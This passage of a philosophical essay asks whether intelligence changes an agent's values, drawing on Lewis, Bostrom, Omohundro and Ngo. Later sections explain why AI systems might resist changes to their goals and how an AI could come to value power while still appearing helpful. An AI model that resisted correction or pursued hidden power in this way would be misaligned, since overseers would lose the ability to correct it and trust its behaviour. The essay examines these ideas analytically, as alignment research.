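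*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) separates beliefs and values even further. The preferences in p_C are about observations. The paper adds intended goals, which are about latent states and are defined on only a subset of the states in the model. The agent works backwards from its goal, finding every state from which it could reach the goal in one step, then in two, and so on until it arrives at its present state. Then it rules out moves that lead to dead ends. In one example, an agent knows how all 100 states of a maze connect but has a goal about only one of them, state 64, which is 12 steps from its starting point in state 20.

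Friston and colleagues also simulated the video game Pong, where the intended goals were states in which the paddle hits the ball. An agent without intended goals played an easy version fluently but struggled with a harder one. An agent with intended goals mastered the harder version in less than three minutes of game time. Programmers usually choose the intended states, as they choose the rewards in planning software. The results show that giving an artificial agent a broad model and narrow goals is useful, but they provide little evidence about whether brains work that way.

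One version of active inference does let beliefs create preferences. Junker and colleagues describe simulations from 2021 by Sajid and colleagues, in which an agent counts the outcomes it observes and comes to prefer the more frequent ones. An agent that met obstacles more often than its goal came to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, notices that it has eaten spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and starts to order it more. Eventually it concludes that it is the kind of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and it eats nothing else for the rest of its life.

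Junker and colleagues think this doesn't adequately explain human preferences, since people can like or dislike a dish after one bite. The agent is still a counterexample to the idea that learning about something never makes an agent care about it. People's fondness for the songs and streets they grew up with may work a little like this.

### Masha's lunch

An agent could store its preferences separately from its predictions and still hold some of its values in how it describes the facts. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people are like this. Her example is Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha says and feels that separating meat from dairy no longer matters. But she still sets Shabbat apart from the rest of the week, thinks of days as ending at sunset, and plans lunch by asking herself "meat or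 dairy?" If she had asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might have ended up with a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former life.

Masha's questions reveal her state space, the set of coarse options and outcomes that she plans with. Nobody can plan with every detail of the world, so everyone has to use a simplified picture of it. Aronowitz takes a formula for the value of such a picture from the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues:

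VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for "value of representation", and c is a simplified picture of the situation. U(π_c) is the expected utility of acting on the best plan the agent can make with that picture, and C(c) is the time and effort it takes to use that picture.

Aronowitz imagines agents that work in hedge mazes. One has to find its way out, another trims the hedges, and another moves obstacles off the paths. The walker needs little more than a floor plan, but the trimmer has to represent the height of the hedges. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

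| Picture of the maze | Value to the walker | Value to the trimmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor plan | 95 − 5 = 90 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Detailed 3D model | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 30 = 70 |

The walker should use the floor plan, and the trimmer should use the detailed model. An observer who saw only which picture each agent used could guess which agent was which. But the picture is not another value the agent has, because the designer chose the goal first, and the goal, the maze and the costs determine which picture is best. Aronowitz calls this relation between goal and picture "mere reflection".

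She thinks people are different because their state spaces have other sources. To study how people divide up experience, psychologists show them videos and ask them to press a key whenever a new event begins. People mostly agree on where the boundaries are. A cue helps them remember something from the same event more than something across a boundary, even when the same amount of time has passed. Some boundaries vary with language. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, for example by coming in and then going upstairs, while German speakers often cover the whole movement with one verb. In 2018 Gerwien and von Stutterheim found that French speakers were also more likely than German speakers to press the key when the direction changed.

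Language, upbringing and general habits, such as treating indoors and outdoors as separate scenes, help to explain a person's state spaces, as do her current goals. If state spaces merely reflected values, her current goals would explain them at least as well as anything else could. Aronowitz adds that this makes sense for creatures with limited minds, because rebuilding their categories after every change of goal would require them to keep translating old knowledge into new terms, which would be slow and risky. She concludes that state spaces are part of what people value, not merely a reflection of it.

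There is good evidence that state spaces have a history of their own, but much weaker evidence that this history consists of values. French speakers who notice a turn on the stairs don't seem to care about turns. Masha's categories come from things she used to value, but she is an imaginary example. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether former values survive in people's state spaces, but infers that they do because people are slow to update stored memories.

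A state space also shows which differences an agent attends to, but not which side of them the agent prefers. A bird lover and a fruit grower who wants to scare birds away may both sort windows, nets and trees by their effects on birds. Aronowitz acknowledges in a note that the same state space can be the best one for many different rewards. Masha's question shows that the distinction between meat and dairy still organises her thinking. To find out whether she cares about it, in the sense of preferring some ways the world could be, we would have to ask whether she would prefer one of two lunches that differed only in whether they mixed meat and dairy.

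Aronowitz thinks there is a practical reason to count state spaces as values anyway. Hamza, another of her characters, always chooses whichever option is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes and takes the double ones, which are slightly safer. He knows that a visible coating would protect birds much better, but he doesn't sort his options by whether they have one. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent, while most people would say he cares about birds and plans badly. By ambivalent, she means that he could become consistent either by changing his categories or by caring less about birds.

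Zaid's case is the reverse. He doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he starts to categorize the world as his brother does. Aronowitz holds that Zaid now has a reason to start caring about birds, though not necessarily a decisive one, because it is better to have coherent values. She isn't sure that this verdict is intuitive. If it is right, a new way of describing the world can give someone a reason to change what they care about. That reason looks weak, though, since Zaid could instead drop the categories. He could also keep them just because they make it easier to talk to his brother, and then it is hard to see why his indifference to birds would be incoherent.

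Aronowitz exempts ideal agents from her argument. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of an act doesn't depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. The keeper can average over high and low rainfall (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) or over wet and dry barometer readings (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.66), and the tree's chance of survival is 0.75 either way. The choice of categories matters only for an agent that can't consider everything. Greater intelligence might therefore weaken the effect, because an agent that can easily try several sets of categories depends less on any one of them. But every finite agent has to simplify, and a more capable one may also take on harder problems, so the effect might never disappear.

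### Blueberries

Aronowitz finds values in categories, while Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, finds them in almost everything a mind does. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen describes reaching for some blueberries and asks where in the body or brain the value is. The circuits that control the hand work as they do because of the hand's size and shape. The visual system has learned to pick out blueberries and brings them to attention more readily than it would if the person didn't like them. Spatial memory tracks where the nearest ones are.

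Benson-Tilsen argues that you can't like blueberries unless you know what they are, and you can't know what they are without some way of investigating them. Valuing a thing depends on being able to refer to it, and people refer to blueberries with the help of their eyes and hands. Different hands would do if they were about as versatile, but something has to play that role. This argument answers the natural objection that eyes and hands are only tools, and that the liking itself is somewhere deeper in the brain.

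Friendship is a richer example. You notice a friend in the street more easily than an acquaintance, and noticing a friend who has been drifting away can revive the friendship. An activity that goes better with the friend reminds you to call them. Benson-Tilsen asks what would be left if someone deleted all your "mere models" of the friend. You might still feel a rush of warmth on meeting them, but you would have lost the habits and memories that used to turn that warmth into time together.

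This is persuasive about people, and Benson-Tilsen claims it with confidence only about people. When the essay considers whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values apart from its abilities, Benson-Tilsen answers "Maybe!" Even human values can become less scattered. For example, if you wrote down that someone was a good friend and later trusted the note, the note alone might preserve the value. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that some values, such as valuing a parliamentary system of government, don't spread through the mind like this.

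The objector also has a better reply than calling the hands and eyes tools. A farm worker who has picked blueberries for twenty years might hate them, yet spot them faster than any customer, handle them more deftly and know where the best bushes are. She has all the perception, memory and skill that Benson-Tilsen describes, and probably more, but she cares about finding blueberries only because she is paid to. If she won the lottery, she would stop caring but keep the skills. So the skills may be necessary for valuing blueberries, and may even be part of valuing them for someone who does, but they aren't sufficient.

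### Does any of this make beliefs bring care?

Even if an agent must have beliefs about blueberries to care about them, it doesn't follow that having those beliefs makes it care. The requirement supports the start of the five-step argument, because an agent that needs some belief about each thing it cares about can't care about more things than it has beliefs about. The requirement is a problem only when an agent loses beliefs or concepts, because the agent might also stop caring about things when that care depended on them.

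Benson-Tilsen's examples establish only this requirement. Aronowitz's examples go further, because Zaid's new categories are supposed to give him a reason to care. But that reason depends on a disputed view about coherence, and Zaid might ignore it. On Ammann's view, every new belief would change what an agent values, but Ammann doesn't explain which beliefs would lead an agent to care about which things.

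The spaghetti eater is the clearest case of an agent coming to care about something through its beliefs, because its learning rule turns a record of what has happened into a preference about what should happen next. It doesn't refute the argument's fourth step, which requires only that an agent can grow more intelligent while its values stay the same, as the agent that expects blue and prefers red can. But if the two agents started with the same preferences and explored the same world, the spaghetti eater would lose those preferences and the other agent would keep them. To predict whether learning will change what an agent wants, we therefore need to know the rule by which it updates its preferences, if any, as well as what it believes and wants today.

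## Does believing that something is good make an agent care about it?

Beliefs about what is good might turn into preferences without the unusual learning rule that the spaghetti eater needed. People who become convinced that helping a flooded town would be good usually become at least slightly inclined to help. If believing that something is good necessarily makes an agent care about it, and if more intelligent agents know more about what is good, then growing intelligence will eventually change the values of any agent that started out caring about something else.

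### Hume and his opponents

Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief moves someone to act only together with a desire. *A treatise of humean nature*, a modern defence, adds that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. If the orchard keeper wants the tree to live, she can reason that it needs rain and so come to want rain, but on this view facts alone could not have led her to want the tree to live.

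*Desire as belief*, first published in 1988 (Lewis, 1999), describes a case that seems to count against Hume. Your department has to hire either Neiss, who is an old friend and pleasant to work with, or Meane, who is neither but is a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis, who sided with Hume, answered that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward to having Neiss as a colleague and feel no such enthusiasm about hiring the best candidate, but you still want to hire the best candidate.

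If "desire" means anything that moves a person, Hume is right by definition. The real disagreement is then about whether some of the states that move us are beliefs, or come automatically with beliefs.

Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (Bromwich 2013). Internalism alone doesn't contradict Hume, because a moral judgement might be a kind of desire rather than a belief. It threatens the argument's fourth step only if moral judgements are beliefs. Other opponents of Hume, whom PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* calls "besire theorists", think some mental states are both beliefs and desires.

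Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. They point to psychopaths and people with depression, who seem to know what they ought to do without feeling motivated to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the hardest case for internalists, the "amoralist", an apparently rational and strong-willed person who makes moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them.

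### Lewis's argument

Lewis tried to refute one opponent of Hume with mathematics. This opponent holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

V(A) is the desirability of A, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, A is either good or not. Lewis called this thesis "Desire as Belief". It is about ideally rational people, since ordinary people want things they believe to be bad.

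Suppose a village may turn its common into a wildflower meadow. Nell lives there and isn't sure whether that would be good. There are four possibilities:

| Possibility | Nell's probability at first | After she learns that the last row is false | After she also learns that the village will plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The village plants, and planting is good | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| The village plants, and planting is not good | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
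| The village doesn't plant, but planting would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0 |
| The village doesn't plant, and planting would not be good | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total probability that planting is good** | **0.60** | **0.75** | **0.60** |

The argument, in the simpler form that Lewis published in 1996, goes like this:

1. Desire as Belief applies to Nell both before and after she learns something, because it is supposed to apply to every rational person.
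2. Learning that the village will plant can't change how desirable planting is to her. Its desirability is an average over only the worlds in which the village plants, so learning that it will plant makes no difference. Lewis's critics call this assumption "Invariance".
3. So learning that the village will plant can't change her probability that planting is good. The two propositions must be independent.
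4. They are independent at first. Her probability that planting is good is 0.60, and it is also 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 if we consider only the worlds in which the village plants.
5. Now she learns that the last row is false. She divides the other three probabilities by 0.8, so that they add up to 1. Her probability that planting is good rises to 0.75, but among the worlds in which the village plants it is still 0.375 ÷ 0.625 = 0.60.
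6. If she then learns that the village will plant, Desire as Belief requires her desire for it to fall from 0.75 to 0.60, while Invariance requires it to stay the same.

The same thing happens with any starting numbers, as long as none of the four possibilities has a probability of zero. Lewis rejected Desire as Belief because he wasn't willing to give up the standard rule for updating probabilities. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that a looser thesis, on which desire only roughly equals belief or is proportional to it, also fails because the gap between desire and belief can be large.

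Lewis's result is awkward for others besides Hume's opponents. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, reports a worry raised by the philosopher Graham Oddie. People who think beliefs about what is good can be true or false may admire someone whose desires perfectly match their beliefs about what is good, even if they don't think such beliefs necessarily motivate anyone. If Lewis is right, a rational person would lose that match after learning very little.

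### Learning about facts and learning about values

In the fifth step, somebody told Nell only that either the village will plant or planting would be good. Williams doubts that a person could rationally learn every such proposition on its own.

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) builds a model from a similar doubt. It describes each possible world by a factual part and an evaluative part, and multiplies the probabilities of the two parts to get the probability of the world. Nell's first column has this form. She gives planting a probability of 0.5 and its being good a probability of 0.6, so the top row is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If she learns only facts, such as whether the village will plant, her beliefs about what is good don't change, and Desire as Belief never leads to a contradiction. A contradiction can arise only if she learns something that mixes fact and value.

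But people often learn about value from facts. If the village follows a careful ecologist's advice, for example, the news that it will plant is evidence that planting is good, so the two are no longer independent. Bradley and List accept this and reply that nobody should insist that desire stay the same in such cases. They conclude that three claims can't all be true: that desire always equals the belief that something is good, that learning a proposition never changes the desire for it, and that facts and values are sometimes correlated. Humeans can reject the first, and believers in Desire as Belief can reject either of the others.

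The ecologist also suggests a different repair. To find the desirability of planting, Nell considers only worlds in which the village plants, so the calculation already includes the ecologist's evidence. Her probability that planting is good doesn't include it. Huw Price proposed comparing like with like in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989):

V(A) = P(A is good | A)

In Nell's table this is 0.60 in all three columns, so the contradiction disappears.

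Lewis replied that Price's version amounts to something else. Apply it to a single complete world, which settles everything, including whether it is itself good. The world's desirability must then be 1 or 0. If G is the proposition that the actual world is one of the good ones, averaging over worlds gives

V(A) = P(G | A)

Campbell (2017) reports in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* that Lewis found this consistent and did not try to refute it. Lewis objected only that it makes every rational agent desire the same objective good, whereas the opponent he had in mind allowed rational agents with the same evidence to want different things. Campbell answers that each agent could have a different G.

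If G can be anything, the formula fits any agent that sorts worlds into two classes, so it doesn't show that a belief about goodness made anyone care. For the keeper, V(A) = P(the tree survives | A). This is the same formula with "the tree survives" in place of G, and it describes her correctly even if she has never thought about what is good. The formula would show that believing something is good makes agents care about it only if every rational agent had to share one G, and the mathematics doesn't require that.

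### "Good" as a moving target

Hájek and Pettit challenge the assumption in Lewis's proof that "planting is good" keeps the same meaning when Nell learns something. They consider theories on which "good" is indexical, like "I" or "here", so what it picks out depends on the speaker and the speaker's state of mind. If "planting is good" means roughly "I approve of planting", then the set of worlds where Nell's sentence is true may change when she learns something. Lewis's proof requires that set to stay fixed, so it doesn't apply to these theories.

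Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any desire we can find some proposition with a matching probability, but there may be no reason to read that proposition as "this is good". Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy reply can still succeed, and that several established moral theories do make "good" or "right" indexical. They also discuss the familiar objection that if "good" means "I approve", then Nell and a neighbour who calls planting bad don't contradict each other, since each is reporting their own attitude. They suggest that the two still have something to argue about if both assume that people's minds work alike, because a difference in approval would then mean that at least one of them had made a mistake.

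For the keeper's case, it matters which indexical theory is correct. If believing that something is good is believing that you approve of it, the belief comes after the caring and can't create it. An agent that learned more about what was "good" would be learning about itself. But Hájek and Pettit also describe a theory on which the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness, where the probabilities are the agent's own but the goodness is the same for everyone. On that theory, a moral discovery could still change what an agent wants.

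### News and degrees of goodness

Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, criticizes Invariance itself, arguing that it conflicts with Jeffrey's decision theory, although Jeffrey accepted a claim that implies it. The conflict arises when desirability is measured on a scale where a tautology has a value of 0. The keeper's tree has a 0.75 chance of surviving, so the news that it will survive is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to her. Once she knows that it will survive, the same news is worth nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), compare this with Socrates' remark in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire what they don't already have.

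So Lewis's argument fails if desire is measured as news. But if Desire as Belief holds on that scale, the keeper's belief that the tree's survival is good must change just because she learns that it has survived. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers change, while the ranking of worlds from better to worse stays the same. That is a reasonable claim about a scale. But anyone who gives each world a fixed utility, as in the keeper's examples, gets Invariance automatically, and then Nell's contradiction returns.

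Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple version of Desire as Belief anyway, for a reason that doesn't depend on a theorem. Suppose you are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. Your probability that saving Ann would be good is high, say 0.95, and it is the same for Bob. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. According to Desire as Belief, your probability that saving both would be good should then be about 1.9, which is impossible. With six friends in the water, your probability that saving any one of them would be good could be at most about 1/6. Some philosophers have proposed switching to causal decision theory, but this doesn't help, because causal decision theorists also think that saving two friends is about twice as desirable as saving one.

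The obvious remedy is to let goodness come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires a thing as much as the goodness they expect from it:

V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A)

This is Jeffrey's formula with "goodness" written in place of "utility". Broome says that Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept it, since they disagree only about the Humean claim that people's desires ultimately determine what makes a world good. *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) proves that even this version can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson think that it avoids this result if the set of worlds that counts as "good to degree i" can change as the agent learns.

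Lewis's theorem therefore shows that, if a rational agent's utilities for complete worlds stay fixed, there must be something it could learn after which its desire for a thing no longer equals the probability of one fixed yes-or-no proposition about that thing's goodness. The theorem still allows that beliefs about goodness always produce some desire, because an internalist never had to say how much. Even if Desire as Belief had turned out to be true, it wouldn't have refuted Hume. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a Humean can agree that rationality requires certain desires to go with certain beliefs, and still hold that a person could have the beliefs without the desires.

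### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals, meaning terminal cares, as perpendicular axes along which possible minds can vary freely. On this view, a superintelligent machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

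The motivating belief objection denies that the sand counter is possible. John Danaher, the philosopher whose statement of it *Superintelligence 9* quotes, thinks it is most powerful in combination with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts waiting for us to discover them. It then has three premises:

1. Some things are objectively worth pursuing, and counting sand for its own sake isn't one of them.
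2. An agent that reasons well enough about everything else will find this out.
3. An agent that fully understands it will be moved to act accordingly.

A realist can defend the second premise by comparing morality with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a number, but a machine that could outwit humanity would certainly know calculus. It would be odd if morality were the one subject such a good reasoner couldn't understand. A realist can defend the third premise with a blog post also called *Moral Motivation*, based on a chapter of the book *Ethical Intuitionism*. The post argues that reason sometimes produces moral judgements and that these can motivate people independently of their desires.

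Realists also have an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, even though he would suffer as much as anyone when Tuesday came. Parfit considers this irrational, and one might expect a much better reasoner to get over it.

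Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and the man could be superb at all of these. Parfit's example may even support Bostrom's view. The man isn't mistaken about what the pain will be like or who will feel it. If he can know all the facts and still have such a strange preference, then learning more facts won't fix whatever is wrong with him.

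### Knowing what is good and not caring

The orthogonality thesis would follow directly if Hume were right, but Bostrom offers three ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong.

One of Bostrom's suggestions is that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs made it want. Danaher expects realists to answer that moral beliefs would override the other desires. A commenter on *Superintelligence 9* adds that the strength of a motive is always relative to other motives, so Bostrom's suggestion amounts to little more than saying that moral beliefs might motivate only weakly. The suggestion may be enough to predict what the sand counter will do, but it is less useful for showing that values can stay the same, because an agent that starts to care about something new, even weakly, has changed its values.

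Bostrom's second suggestion is that high intelligence may not bring the relevant moral beliefs. Danaher compares this to Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution might have produced false but useful beliefs, because it rewards survival rather than truth. Danaher thinks an advanced AI would probably have mostly true beliefs, partly because its makers would want it to. But Bostrom needs only the narrower claim that it could lack true moral beliefs, which Danaher finds harder to defeat. The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness here. An engineer who gets the calculus wrong may find out when a bridge falls down, but if the sand counter wrongly believes that counting sand is the highest good, it will count just as much sand and none of its predictions need fail.

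The remaining suggestion is that a superintelligent system might be too alien to have beliefs or desires at all. Danaher finds this hard to imagine. Even if such a system is possible, it has no bearing on whether an agent can gain beliefs while still caring about the same things, since it would have no beliefs and care about nothing.

A more direct reply is that an agent could learn what is good and not care about it. Suppose the keeper reads moral philosophy and becomes 90 per cent sure that it would be better to fell her tree and build a clinic. She can add this distinction to her world model without changing any utilities, as with the beetles' spots. Felling the tree still has a desirability of 0, so she keeps watering it.

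An internalist will say that she doesn't really believe felling the tree would be good, and has only learned which things other people call good. This reply defends the objection's third premise but weakens its second. If making a sincere moral judgement requires being motivated to act on it, an agent could know every argument in ethics, predict perfectly what moral experts would conclude, and still not make the judgement. We would then need a separate reason to think that intelligence produces the judgement as well as the knowledge.

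The realist's best answer is that being moved is part of understanding, so an agent that isn't moved has missed something true. Bostrom can grant this, because an agent could lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully and still plan brilliantly. It is harder to reconcile with the five-step argument, whose third step treats growing intelligence as largely a matter of gaining more and better beliefs. On the realist's view, the keeper's ignorance about the clinic is a gap in her beliefs. She could still learn a vast amount about everything else without her values changing, which is all that the fourth step requires, but she couldn't learn everything and keep those values.

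Most people are brought up to want to do what is good before they have settled views about what that is. So when they become convinced that something is good and change course, as they often do, only their instrumental cares change, as the keeper's did after her soil test. These changes look like evidence for the realist, but to support the motivating belief objection we would need an agent that started without the desire to do good and acquired it just by finding out that something was good.

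## Would an agent keep its values as it grew more intelligent?

An agent's values could change even if it learned nothing new about what is good. The agent might decide to change them, or experience, ageing or training might change them without its consent. The best-known argument that values will last is that an agent able to choose its future values would usually choose the ones it already has.

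Suppose someone offers the orchard keeper a pill that would make her care about a walnut tree instead of her apple tree. She has enough water for only one tree and will give it to the one she cares about. A tree survives with probability 0.9 if she waters it and 0.3 if she doesn't.

| | Apple tree's chance | Walnut tree's chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse the pill | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Take the pill | 0.3 | 0.9 |

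She has to decide before taking the pill, so she uses her current values, under which a living apple tree has a utility of 1 and the walnut doesn't matter. Refusing is worth 0.9 and taking the pill is worth 0.3, so she refuses. If she took it, she would be glad afterwards, because the two scores would be reversed under her new values. But that gives her no reason to take it now, because she wants the apple tree to live and has no separate wish to have desires that come true.

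*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that reasoning like this would lead almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible. It would resist being made to want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and finds the word "drive" misleading, since most people file their tax returns without feeling any drive to do so. The argument covers only terminal cares. An agent should change its instrumental ones whenever it learns something relevant, as the keeper did when she tested her soil.

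The same reasoning allows an agent to gamble with its values. Suppose a different pill would make the keeper a better gardener and raise the apple tree's chance to 0.98, but with a risk r of also switching her care to the walnut, which would leave the apple tree at 0.3. She should take it if

(1 − r) × 0.98 + r × 0.3 > 0.9

This is true whenever r is below about 0.12. An agent that wants to keep its values can therefore have good reason to accept some risk of losing them in return for greater ability. Over ten improvements, each with a 5 per cent chance of changing its values, the agent would have about a 40 per cent chance of losing them.

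### When a change would pay

Sometimes the calculation favours a change. Suppose the keeper and her brother share a well and waste so much water fighting over it that each tree has only a 0.5 chance. If both took a pill that made them care equally about the two trees, they would share the water and each tree would have a 0.7 chance. That is better by her present values, so she should take the pill if he does. Bagiński's *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* describes this kind of compromise as the most commonly discussed case in which changing one's preferences is rational. Omohundro lists harsher bargains. A system that has become very poor might accept money to start valuing a marketer's products, and one that has lost a war might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

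If the keeper promised to share, her brother would have little reason to trust her, because she would gain by breaking the promise. Bostrom suggests that an agent in this position might make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others check that it had done so. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extend the idea to threats and blackmail. They think that AIs in highly competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function, the one that influences other agents most favourably. This requires other agents to be able to observe at least part of an AI's utility function.

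Miller and colleagues see a conflict here with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because an AI's intelligence would affect which values it adopted. But they are predicting which values competing agents will end up with, while the thesis is about which minds are possible. An agent with no rivals would have no reason to make these changes.

Bostrom also describes exceptions that don't involve bargaining. An agent might already want to become more compassionate. Or it might delete part of its utility function to save storage, if that part is very unlikely to affect a decision. Bagiński adds the case of an agent that gives up a concept it had used to state its preferences, and so has to rework them. The pill calculation is less useful in that case, because the agent may no longer be able to score anything clearly by its old preferences.

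People often let their values drift without making any calculation like this. One of Bostrom's examples is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Perhaps this person already wants to become someone who cares in that way, or wants the experience of being a parent and accepts the change as part of it. Either way, they would be accepting the change because of values they already have.

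### Simplifying one's values

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes a more gradual change, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientific beliefs can change in a similar way, as when physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists have to balance simplicity against fit with the data. Ngo thinks that agents revising their values balance simplicity against "conservatism", meaning the preservation of their existing values and goals.

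Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Honesty and promises then matter because of their effects on welfare. This gives utilitarians clear answers where their intuitions gave none, but they must also accept some conclusions that most people find wrong. Ngo says utilitarianism therefore appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

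To illustrate this trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a person has 20 moral rules that together settle 100 familiar cases, and then thinks of a single principle that gives the same verdict in 90 of them. Each option gets a penalty of one point for each rule or principle it contains, plus w points for each old verdict it changes. The penalty is 20 for the old rules and 1 + 10w for the new principle, so the principle has the lower penalty if w is below 1.9. Two people with the same rules and equally good reasoning could make different choices because one of them gives more weight to the old verdicts.

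Growing intelligence can change an agent's values because an agent can't adopt a principle it hasn't thought of. Ngo adds that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts the agent already has. For example, it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. Better beliefs can therefore lead to new values by making a simpler alternative available, even if beliefs about what is good don't motivate anyone.

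But the agent also has to want simpler values, or something else has to push it towards them. The keeper has only one terminal care, so she has almost nothing to simplify. Even people systematise their values selectively, and Ngo notes that they rarely feel any urge to do so with their taste in food. The process is most likely to affect agents that start with many loosely connected values, as most people do and AI systems may well do too.

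Ngo worries that an AI which values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value "gaining power over the world". Its behaviour might not change at first, because an AI that used to value being helpful could keep helping people as a means to its new goal. An AI that was at all conservative would be reluctant to change its values in this way, and Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people are. But training could simplify an AI's values without the AI choosing it, and the argument about the pill applies only to changes that the agent controls.

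Training can also make values narrower. If an AI has learned to value resources in general, and its developers then train it only in settings where money is the sole resource, it may end up valuing just money. Ngo calls this "value concretization", and it can happen even if the AI has discovered nothing that makes money seem better than other resources.

### New things and new ways of thinking

Ammann doubts that real agents ever get to accept or refuse a change of values, partly because they keep meeting new kinds of things. Asked whether an agent should fix its values or let them change, she answers "you simply don't get the choice". She accepts that decision theory gives powerful AIs some reason to keep their values fixed, but her best guess is that even these AIs would be so entangled with their surroundings that their values would continue to change.

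An agent that meets something new may need to add to its values without reversing any of them. Suppose the keeper's old tree has died, but a cutting from it is growing in another county. Whatever she decides about the cutting, she can keep every preference she had before. But the argument for preserving her values doesn't determine what she should decide, because her present values don't cover the case. Two keepers could start with identical values, preserve them perfectly, and still disagree about whether the cutting is worth saving.

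Ammann's other idea is that agents change whether they like it or not. The keeper can refuse a pill, but she can't avoid getting older. How much this matters depends on how often large conceptual upheavals happen, which Ammann treats as an empirical question. An agent might reach a set of concepts good enough for everything it later encountered, and never have to revise them. Ammann thinks upheavals are probably frequent, but says this would be hard to confirm.

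Bagiński suggests treating expected utility theory as an ideal to aim at, or as a simplified model, like the ideal gas in physics, that we can add details to as needed. On that reading, the pill calculation shows what an agent has reason to do if it has the choice, but predicts nothing about agents that don't have that choice.

Benson-Tilsen describes how a value can lose its influence even though nobody has tampered with it. The example in *Ah Motiva 2* is valuing a parliamentary system of government. Someone with this value wants a parliament to make the decisions, including on matters nobody has thought of yet, but the value doesn't specify what the budget should be or which laws to pass. If somebody invents a technology that the parliament can't understand, and it shifts power to the people who can, the parliament may go on debating and voting as before while other people make the decisions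 that matter.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the same thing can happen within a mind when it develops a new way of thinking. Values that can use the new thinking gain control, and they have no reason to share it with values that can't. Banning the new thinking doesn't easily prevent this, because whatever enforces the ban has to understand that thinking well enough to recognise it.

An orchard keeper who cares about one old tree might also have a mild liking for money. She learns accounting and begins to plan the whole orchard with spreadsheets that track yield and price. She never stops caring about the tree, but the spreadsheets don't include its value to her. One spring, she decides based on the figures to clear a corner of the orchard, and she signs the contract before she remembers that the tree grows there.

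This kind of loss requires a rival value that can take over, so an agent that cares about only one thing is at less risk. A good planner might also foresee the problem and add a column for the tree. But she would have to notice what the spreadsheet left out, and the better it worked for everything else, the less reason she would have to look. Benson-Tilsen supports the argument with an analogy to politics and gives no measured cases. If the argument is right, refusing to alter a value isn't always enough to preserve its influence, and an agent may have to work out what the value means in each new way of thinking.

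### Finding out what one values

Some apparent changes in values may be changes in beliefs about those values. In *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, John Wentworth and David Lorell point out that people often say they used to think they wanted something, but found it disappointing once they tried it. These people sound like they are correcting a mistake about their own values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain treats its reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, as evidence about what it values.

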